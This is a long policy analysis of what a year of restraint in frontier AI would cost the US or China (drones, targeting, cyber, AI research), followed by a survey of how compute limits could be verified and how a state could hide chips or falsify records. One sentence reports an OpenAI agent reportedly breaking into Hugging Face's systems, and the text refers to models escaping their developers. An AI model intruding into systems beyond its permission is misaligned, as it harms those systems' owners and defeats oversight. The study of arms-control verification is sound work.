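Drone guidance benefits least from the newest general models. A drone attacking through radio jamming cannot connect to a data center, so its guidance software has to run on board. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, while a small drone's computer might have 8 gigabytes. Software that recognizes a tank in a camera image may need only a few million parameters, and it has to process each frame in a few hundredths of a second.

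In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That gain came from software far less capable than the general models of the time. To repeat it, an army would need cameras, battlefield footage and factories that can mass-produce drones.

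Frontier models can help indirectly when engineers use them to write guidance code or label footage for a smaller model, though a year-old model can do much of that work too. Hickey imagines general models in a command center directing many autonomous weapons at once. A better model might matter more there, because the limits of an onboard computer would no longer apply.

### Intelligence analysis and targeting

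The best-known case is Claude's use in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) traces Maven back to a Google project for analyzing video. Maven now generates targets by comparing classified and open sources, matches munitions to them, and assesses the damage afterwards. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

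Accounts of Claude's role differ. OODA Loop relays a Washington Post report that American forces used Maven, with Claude integrated, to find and prioritize 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from government systems hours before the bombing. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post's reporting, the military kept using Claude because it had become too important to remove. Defense One calls Claude an add-on to Maven, whose data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. On this account, Claude does not recommend targets itself but coordinates Maven's other models and gives operators a simpler way to work with them. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also describes treating Claude as the main driver of American targeting as a mistake.

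Both accounts could be right. An interface may be unnecessary to a system's design but still hard to remove during a war, once operators have learned to work through it. Estimating m would require knowing how many of the targets Claude helped to find, and how much slower the campaign would have been without it or with an older model. Public reporting does not establish either. The scale and pace of the strikes on Iran were new, but RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the American military began bringing AI into targeting nearly a decade ago, and that China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain use it too.

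The war also exposed a bottleneck in checking targets, which a newer model might not remove. An American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that planners were producing targets faster than they could check them. A better model using the same outdated database would have repeated the error, though one that also checked recent satellite images might have caught it.

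Chinese military researchers and buyers have shown interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. They adapted it with only about 100,000 military dialogue records. In October 2025, Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and on a military vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that uses DeepSeek's technology. Tenders show what an army wants to buy, which may be very different from what works in the field. They are also weak evidence that open models are good enough for military use, since the PLA cannot simply buy the leading American ones.

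### Cyber operations

A lead of a few months matters much more in hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the benchmarks measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a vulnerability it is given (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In June, Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated the overall gap at only 6 percent. A country's models can therefore be nearly level on average but far behind in a skill of direct military value.

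Finding software flaws before a rival does is also an advantage. Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws. A year-old model can find 40 of them, and the newest model can find those 40 and another 30. A state with the newest model can repair those 30 on its own computers and use them to attack a rival that does not know they exist. Within a year the rival's models will find them too, so the state has to keep its models ahead to maintain its advantage.

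The benchmark leaves out much of a real operation. Attackers need a way into the target's network and some idea of what they will find there, and defenders lose much of the benefit of a better model if they take months to install patches. But the OpenAI agent that reportedly got into Hugging Face's systems did so outside any benchmark. A restrained state would probably notice its disadvantage soonest in cyber operations.

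### Weapons research

There is little public evidence on how much frontier models help weapons research. They should help more with this research than with drone guidance, because design problems are open-ended and a laboratory can use as much computing power as it can afford. But design is only part of the work. If a missile program takes three years of design and seven of building and testing, a model that makes design three times as fast cuts the total from ten years to eight. A model that makes design ten times as fast saves only about eight months more, unless it also reduces the need for tests.

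A state may also be able to use specialized models for some work that might seem to require the best general model. Hickey's example of AI's scientific potential, AlphaFold, is a specialized model that predicts the structure of proteins.

The spillover would be enormous if advanced AI produced a weapon that could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Katzke and Futerman assume superintelligence would. James Fearon argues against this assumption in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A state trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once could not rehearse the attack. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command networks from outside systems and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed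 rival, which limits how large m can be. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger that both states share.

Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly expected a disarming weapon would behave as if m were very large. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes lowering the stakes by making the United States better able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. In the payoff model, this would reduce what a restrained state loses when its rival pushes ahead.

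### AI research

Frontier models matter most directly to the people who build them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at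 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of this.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if labor and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress with the same chips takes nine times the labor. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, settles on a speed-up of perhaps ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported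 a speed-up of about twelve times.

Another calculation, made by METR (2026) in July, gives a lower figure. It starts from an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. If coding was half their work and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic model gives a speed-up of about 2.8 times, the square root of 8. This counts only the help with coding, so the full speed-up is at least this large if these assumptions hold.

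Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and once Tadepalli counts those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but this does not address Tadepalli's argument about chips for experiments.

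The dispute matters for the rivalry between states. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. American firms have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the same ratio held for research compute, a Chinese laboratory with equally good researchers and models would progress at about 42 percent of the American speed. A better model and a larger stock of chips would reinforce each other, and a state could not make up for a chip shortage just by copying the model.

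Faster research also makes a lag of the same length represent more progress. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when the leader's newest model doubles the leader's pace. The rival continues at the old pace for seven months, until it has an equally good model and doubles its own. It is still seven months behind, but the gap has grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to fourteen. A state that had stopped developing frontier systems would never get the model that doubles its pace.

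METR studied one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. Faster AI research also strengthens a state's military or economy only when someone uses the resulting models.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that nations gain power mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its factories. Japan later led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because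 American firms and universities spread computing more widely.

A slightly worse model can add more to economic output than the best one if it is used more widely. For example, if the newest model raises productivity by 30 percent in the work where people use it, and they use it in a fifth of all work, output rises by 6 percent. A year-old model that raises productivity by only 20 percent but is used in half of all work raises output by 10 percent.

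In a summary of their July 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Kahl and Mitre reject the idea of a single AI race between the United States and China. They describe five: to innovate at the frontier, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid. They see a narrow American lead in the first and a weaker American position in the rest. They point out that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers. McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, thinks the ability to use AI at scale matters far more than having the best model. Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficiency and adoption than in AGI.

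Ding has rated China's ability to adopt technology lower, finding in earlier work that the country ranks much higher on producing new technology than on spreading it. If he is right, China has more to gain from better adoption than from a better model, as the United States does if Kahl and Mitre are right. Both views imply that a year's restraint at the frontier would cost either economy less than talk of a single race suggests.

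The historical evidence comes from technologies that took decades to spread, which limits how well it applies to AI. A business can start using a new AI model the day it appears, and a capable enough model could help integrate itself into the business. Kahl and Mitre's five races also overlap. Kahl and Mitre recommend strict export controls to protect the American lead at the frontier, but those controls also withhold the chips Chinese companies would use to serve customers at home and abroad.

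### Revenue and chips

For frontier AI companies, commercial competition is hard to separate from frontier development because sales pay for the next model. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that these companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that money goes into more computing power. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies' large supply of chips lets them both train models and serve customers on a scale that Chinese competitors cannot easily match.

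A company that stopped improving its best model would soon lose revenue, leaving it less money for chips. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. A company that paused for a year while others continued would therefore spend about eight months of that year competing with equally good models that anyone could download.

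If every company paused together, none would lose customers to a rival with a better model, and they could still compete on price and service. Open-weight models would still catch up and reduce their profits. Because power depends on having the most capable systems, a company or country would therefore lose much more by pausing alone than by joining a joint pause.

### What a year's restraint would cost

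A state that held back for a year while its rival continued would lose much more in some of the five uses than in others. This is a judgment based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured m.

| Use | Likely cost | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | Very small | Swarms that need a large model at a command post |
| Intelligence analysis and targeting | Small to moderate | Evidence that newer models check targets much better |
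| Cyber operations | Large, and felt within months | Much faster repair of software flaws |
| Weapons research | Small in the first year, uncertain later | Simulation that replaces physical tests |
| AI research | Large | Proof that more chips caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic |

The AI research row becomes more important over time. The benefits of faster AI research would reach cyber operations within months but take years to reach weapons programs and most armies. A short pause would therefore put little beyond cyber operations at risk, while a long one would give the rival's faster research time to improve nearly everything else.

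## Checking restraint without exposing military and commercial secrets

A state that stops frontier development for more than a few months needs to know whether its rival has stopped too. It can learn part of this from satellites and spies, and could learn more from inspectors. But an inspector who enters a data center to look for a forbidden training run may also learn how the host's army chooses targets or how its best company trains models.

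### When inspections give too much away

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace this problem to two features of a technology. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is high for warships, which carry guns and armor that cargo ships lack, but low for uranium enrichment, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more monitoring a deal needs, since a state could otherwise cheat by passing off military work as civilian.

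The more widely a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy (its integration), the more each inspection reveals. If two states banned armed drones but allowed all others, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories. They would see how many unarmed military drones the country could build, which would help an enemy choose targets in a war, and power systems that a competitor could copy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about tanks or aircraft.

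The two features make each other worse. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state, and each inspection of a technology with few uses reveals secrets worth 1. If military use is easy to recognize, two inspections are enough, and the state loses 2. If military use is hard to recognize, the deal takes eight inspections, and the state loses 8 but still comes out ahead. If military use is easy to recognize but the technology has many uses, each inspection might reveal secrets worth 4, so the state again loses 8 over two inspections. If military use is hard to recognize and the technology has many uses, the state needs eight inspections at 4 each and loses 32, which is more than the deal is worth, so no sensible government would sign.

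Vaynman and Volpe's own cases include one of each kind:

| | Military use is easy to recognize | Military use is hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Naval vessels: agreements that states checked through their own intelligence | Space technology since 1970: talks on new limits, but no agreement |

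They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control.

### A test on 24 weapon technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They left out components, support functions such as communications, manufacturing techniques, and technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity. They checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. They then rated each technology high or low on distinguishability and integration, with separate ratings for military and civilian integration. Five of the 24 technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 cases.

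| Military use | Range of uses | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognize | Few | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to recognize | Many | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to recognize | Few | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to recognize | Many | 5 | 1 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. States reached none on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 or space technology since 1970. Among hard-to-recognize technologies with few uses, states limited nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. Of the 16 agreements on widespread but recognizable technologies, victors imposed three on defeated powers. Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 cases and moderate support in one, and count five as neutral.

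The totals are better evidence about distinguishability than about integration. States reached agreements in all 18 cases where military use was easy to recognize, however widespread the technology was, and in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. The evidence for a separate effect of integration comes from those 11 cases, with three agreements in the six outside the dead zone and one in the five inside it. That difference depends on a judgment call, because chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 have the same ratings (hard to recognize, few military uses, many civilian ones), but Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had put both there, the counts would be two in six outside and two in five inside, which is hardly a difference. If they had put neither there, the dead zone would contain four cases and no agreements.

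The histories of individual technologies are more convincing. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s. The Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large open pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more equal nuclear balance also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that explains how analysts used physical differences to tell missiles from space rockets.

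Space technology changed in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, because the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while their satellite talks were making no progress.

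### Marking military AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe describe it as a technology that improves many others, and their rules exclude technologies that do only that. Their forecast that attempts to control AI will fail therefore extends the theory to a case with no close precedent in the data. In 2023 they suggested that states should regulate how others use AI instead of what AI others possess, and conceded that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding that late might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not protect against an AI system that nobody can shut down.

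Many people have proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe, who developed their argument in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, call the idea "fundamentally flawed". States accept IAEA inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. To check a general AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. AI also makes other weapons harder to recognize. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins, for example, so it can look like an automated cargo ship.

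Their alternative would let states put AI into weapons but make those weapons recognizable. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common technical standards. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and design them so that auditors can follow their reasoning. Members would share military AI only with countries that adopted the same standards. Companies would join to keep their government customers, much as American chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention when being shut out of regulated markets threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

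A watermark is useful when a system's owner wants others to know what the system is. A state hiding a weapon would leave the watermark out, and inspectors would again have to look inside supposedly civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel is possible only if no member can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings a limited advantage, and the first state to build AGI cannot use it to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions mean that the spillover m must be modest, and restraint is easier in that case anyway. The cartel would also do little to prevent a shared catastrophe, because a civilian model that escaped its developers would be just as dangerous as a military one.

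### Military and civilian use at each stage of a model's life

Hickey applies the same theory to each stage in the life of a general AI model. Algorithms reveal least about their purpose, and most training data reveals little more. The smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model are more informative, since labelled missile photographs are clearer evidence of military use than a copy of the internet. Hickey rates computing power slightly higher, because outsiders can trace the machines that make advanced chips and detect the heat and power use of large data centers. The more general a trained model is, the harder it is to identify its purpose.

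Military use is easiest to recognize from the equipment a model controls. In 2009, Vladimir Putin welcomed an American decision to rely on the Aegis missile defense system. The system could stop Iranian missiles but not most Russian ones, which made its purpose clear. Hickey worries that a general model able to predict any missile's path would make this kind of reassurance harder, although the interceptors would still have a limited range.

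Hickey also proposes looking at how much civilian progress carries over into military use. If a 10 percent improvement in civilian models improves military systems by 1 percent, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival has little reason to worry about civilian progress. If the ratio is close to 1, military systems improve almost as much as civilian models, so civilian progress is also an arms buildup. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024. Claude's use in the American targeting system during the war on Iran suggests that it has risen since.

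Hickey therefore concludes that states should limit weapon platforms instead of models. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles, read the serial numbers and watched the other side destroy its missiles. Inspectors could count drones in the same way but could hardly confirm which model the drones run, because the owner can change the software after the inspection. For models, Hickey suggests that states test each other's systems for dangerous abilities, since a test can show what a model does without showing how its developers built it. This would work best for models that are already public, because a state whose model could find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers would want to keep that result secret.

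### A limit that ignores purpose

All of these difficulties affect deals that allow civilian AI and restrict military AI. A limit on frontier development can apply to both. If two states agree to cap the training compute for any one model, a medical model above the cap breaks the rule just as a targeting model does. Inspectors need to know the size of a training run but not the model's purpose.

Such a limit removes one of Vaynman and Volpe's two obstacles but leaves the other, which is that inspections can expose secrets. Data centers serve armies, intelligence agencies and thousands of companies, so inspectors could still learn a great deal. Neither state could exempt its military data centers, because they would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden run. On this view, AI belongs with warships and aircraft, where states reached agreements despite the secrets at stake. But a limit on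 AI would be harder to check, because spies can't count computations the way they can count battleships. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a large training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering millions of users' questions.

A limit that ignores purpose also blocks beneficial work. In the 1960s, the superpowers could have avoided having to tell missiles from space rockets by banning all large rockets, but that would have ended both space programs. A limit on all large training runs would delay new medicines along with new weapons, so it makes sense only for models dangerous enough to justify that delay.

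### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two questions: whether a state's declared chips are doing what the state says, and whether it has other chips that it hasn't declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 hardware mechanisms are to use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares ways to combine such mechanisms. This table sets out the main options.

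| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that leave a declared site | The site's location, layout and number of chips | Ready if states grant access |
| Chips prove their location remotely | Chips that someone has moved | An approximate location | Close for software versions |
| A verifier repeats samples of recorded work | False records and missing computing time | Code, data and models, unless the verifier's computers are secure | Research stage |
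| Devices record traffic between chips | Work that does not match the records | Potentially anything that passes between the chips | Design stage |
| Sealed processors check each chip's work | Forbidden runs | Very little, if the seal holds | Probably years away |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large runs that need many groups | How the owner has wired the chips | Close for equipment outside the chip |
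| Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever the staff reveal | Ready, but nobody knows how reliable |

Counting chips is the simplest check and reveals the least about software. Inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none are removed. But a rival would still learn from the count how much computing power an army has, and a list of sites would help anyone planning sabotage.

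Remote checks reveal less. A server sends a chip a coded message, and the delay before the chip answers gives the maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. If the answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers, since a state that extracted the key could answer from anywhere.

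Both methods depend on knowing where the chips are. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe say that AI development lacks the choke points found in technologies that need specialized factories, and that DeepSeek kept building competitive models despite American chip controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a very narrow supply chain. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. The supply chain matters more for a limit on training compute, because inspectors have to find chips rather than better methods. But better methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, so the limit would have to fall over time.

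### Checking records of computing work

Counting chips shows how much computing a state could do. Inspectors can find out what it did by asking each data center for a record of its jobs and checking whether the record leaves enough computing time unexplained for a forbidden run.

Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A run that reaches the limit takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors must account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out a forbidden run. In a country with a million such chips, they must account for more than 99.2 percent.

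Inspectors can check a training run by repeating only part of it. During training, a developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used between saves. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and compares the results with the saved copies. If 0.8 percent of the recorded intervals are false, about 570 random checks give a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

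The number of checks is therefore manageable, but finding a place to run them is difficult because repeating the work requires the developer's code, data and model. Scher and Thiergart would use a data center that both states trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". A state might also design false records that pass these checks, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Newer designs try to reduce what the verifier sees. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record that anyone can check with little computation and little loss of privacy, even if the program that produces the record helps the trainer cheat. The verifier still needs the model's full state at the start of training. *OVIG* (2026) compares the small adjustments that training makes to a model and allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees,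 but according to *OVIG* they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

### Letting a machine do the looking

If neither state trusts the other's inspectors, a device could examine the computing work and report only whether it broke the rules. One design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor would count operations or compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job, then report to a foreign government whether the chip had stayed within the limit, without revealing the model.

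Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that such designs were still at the research stage. For counters built into new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough chips have them, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode that hides a job from the computer's owner, but Ansari reports that it cannot yet cover work spread across many chips, which includes all frontier training.

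Another approach is to monitor the cables that carry data into and out of an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records this traffic for later checks. The records would provide raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but determining whether that use complied with a treaty would require other tools. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in such external devices, because some could work with chips that are not themselves secure.

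Inspectors might not need to see what a data center is running if they could make forbidden work impractical there. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This could work because training requires far more communication than answering questions. One full set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a thousand-word answer is a few kilobytes. The owner could keep serving customers or running military software without showing anyone the code. But developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so slow links would still hinder a large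 run, though probably less each year.

Power use and network traffic can also reveal what kind of computing job is running. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software used these signals to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had tried to fool it. A government could make training look like other work, and the error rate in that case is unknown.

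The checks that are ready now reveal the most, while those that protect secrets still need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic because more access can often make up for missing technology, and a frightened government might grant it. Vaynman and Volpe's history suggests that governments are very reluctant to grant such access. Switching chips off partly avoids the problem. An inspector can confirm that a chip has no power without learning what it previously ran, so a state could keep its most sensitive work secret if it were willing to do less of it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt.

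### A hidden tenth

The example so far assumes that inspectors know about every chip. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19. They finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If a state declares 90,000 of these chips and hides 10,000, the hidden tenth needs about 290 days for the same run. The result depends heavily on the size of the run:

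| Size of the run (FLOP) | 100,000 chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^27 | 290 days | 8 years |

The lowest figure is the strictest limit among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A hidden site could exceed it in a few days.

A data center with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is near the smallest size that satellites can detect. It needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. In a small test, software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

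These figures are for sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that determined concealment could hide 10,000 chips, and they cannot rule out 100,000, though hiding that many would be difficult. Enough chips are missing to fill such sites, since Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million. That million is an upper limit on what a cheater could have, because chips missing from public records may be doing ordinary work.

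A state could also spread its hidden chips over many small sites. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. Tracking works well for new chips but does not find chips hidden before the agreement began.

People may be the best source on hidden sites, because builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers all know something about them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would encourage whistleblowers to see reporting such a site as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. The paper argues that states would sign only if many people feared AI, and that some of those people would speak up. That may be true of a country as a whole, but a government that meant to cheat would choose its staff for loyalty and could threaten their families.

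All these methods have more time to detect a longer run. If a hidden site has a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, a 29-day run has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected, while a 290-day run has only about a 37 percent chance. Better algorithms would shorten the run, and a state could develop them in secret with far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, some of which target covert projects. It includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks, and monitoring what researchers work on would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

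An honest state can discover cheating late and still catch up. If it has kept its own 100,000 chips in working order, it can finish the same run in 29 days, so it could discover the cheating as late as day 260 and still finish at about the same time as the cheater. If the cheater's secret algorithms halved the computing it needed, the honest state would have to discover the cheating by about day 115. A state has less reason to cheat if it could lose its lead this way, but if it cheats anyway, the response restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

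## Where a line between the two contests could be drawn

The governments of the United States and China have to agree on what they are giving up before anyone can check that they have given it up. They could limit the computing that goes into a model, what the finished model can do, how people use it, or the use of AI to build better AI. An ideal limit would block the work most likely to end in a shared catastrophe and leave both countries free to compete over everything else. If a limit also blocks work that an army or an industry badly wants, the spillover m returns and gives them a reason to cheat again.

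### Training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with two thresholds for training runs:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
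| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, and one with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24. Nobody would be allowed to train a model like it again, although people could keep using the existing model.

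The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily but could hardly exceed the upper one.

These rules would allow much near-term competition to continue. Armies and companies could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for AI with a single safe application, such as self-driving cars. Software that guides a small drone is far below the lower threshold. But both countries would have to stop at roughly today's general models, perhaps for decades, and MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. The loss would be greatest in cyber operations and AI research.

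In return, a low cap on compute covers a wide range of shared dangers, because a system that is never trained cannot escape its developers or help anyone make a pathogen.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates a sixfold annual fall. At that rate, two years after a 10^25 FLOP cap is set, developers could stay under it and still train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 36 times the cap, when it was set.

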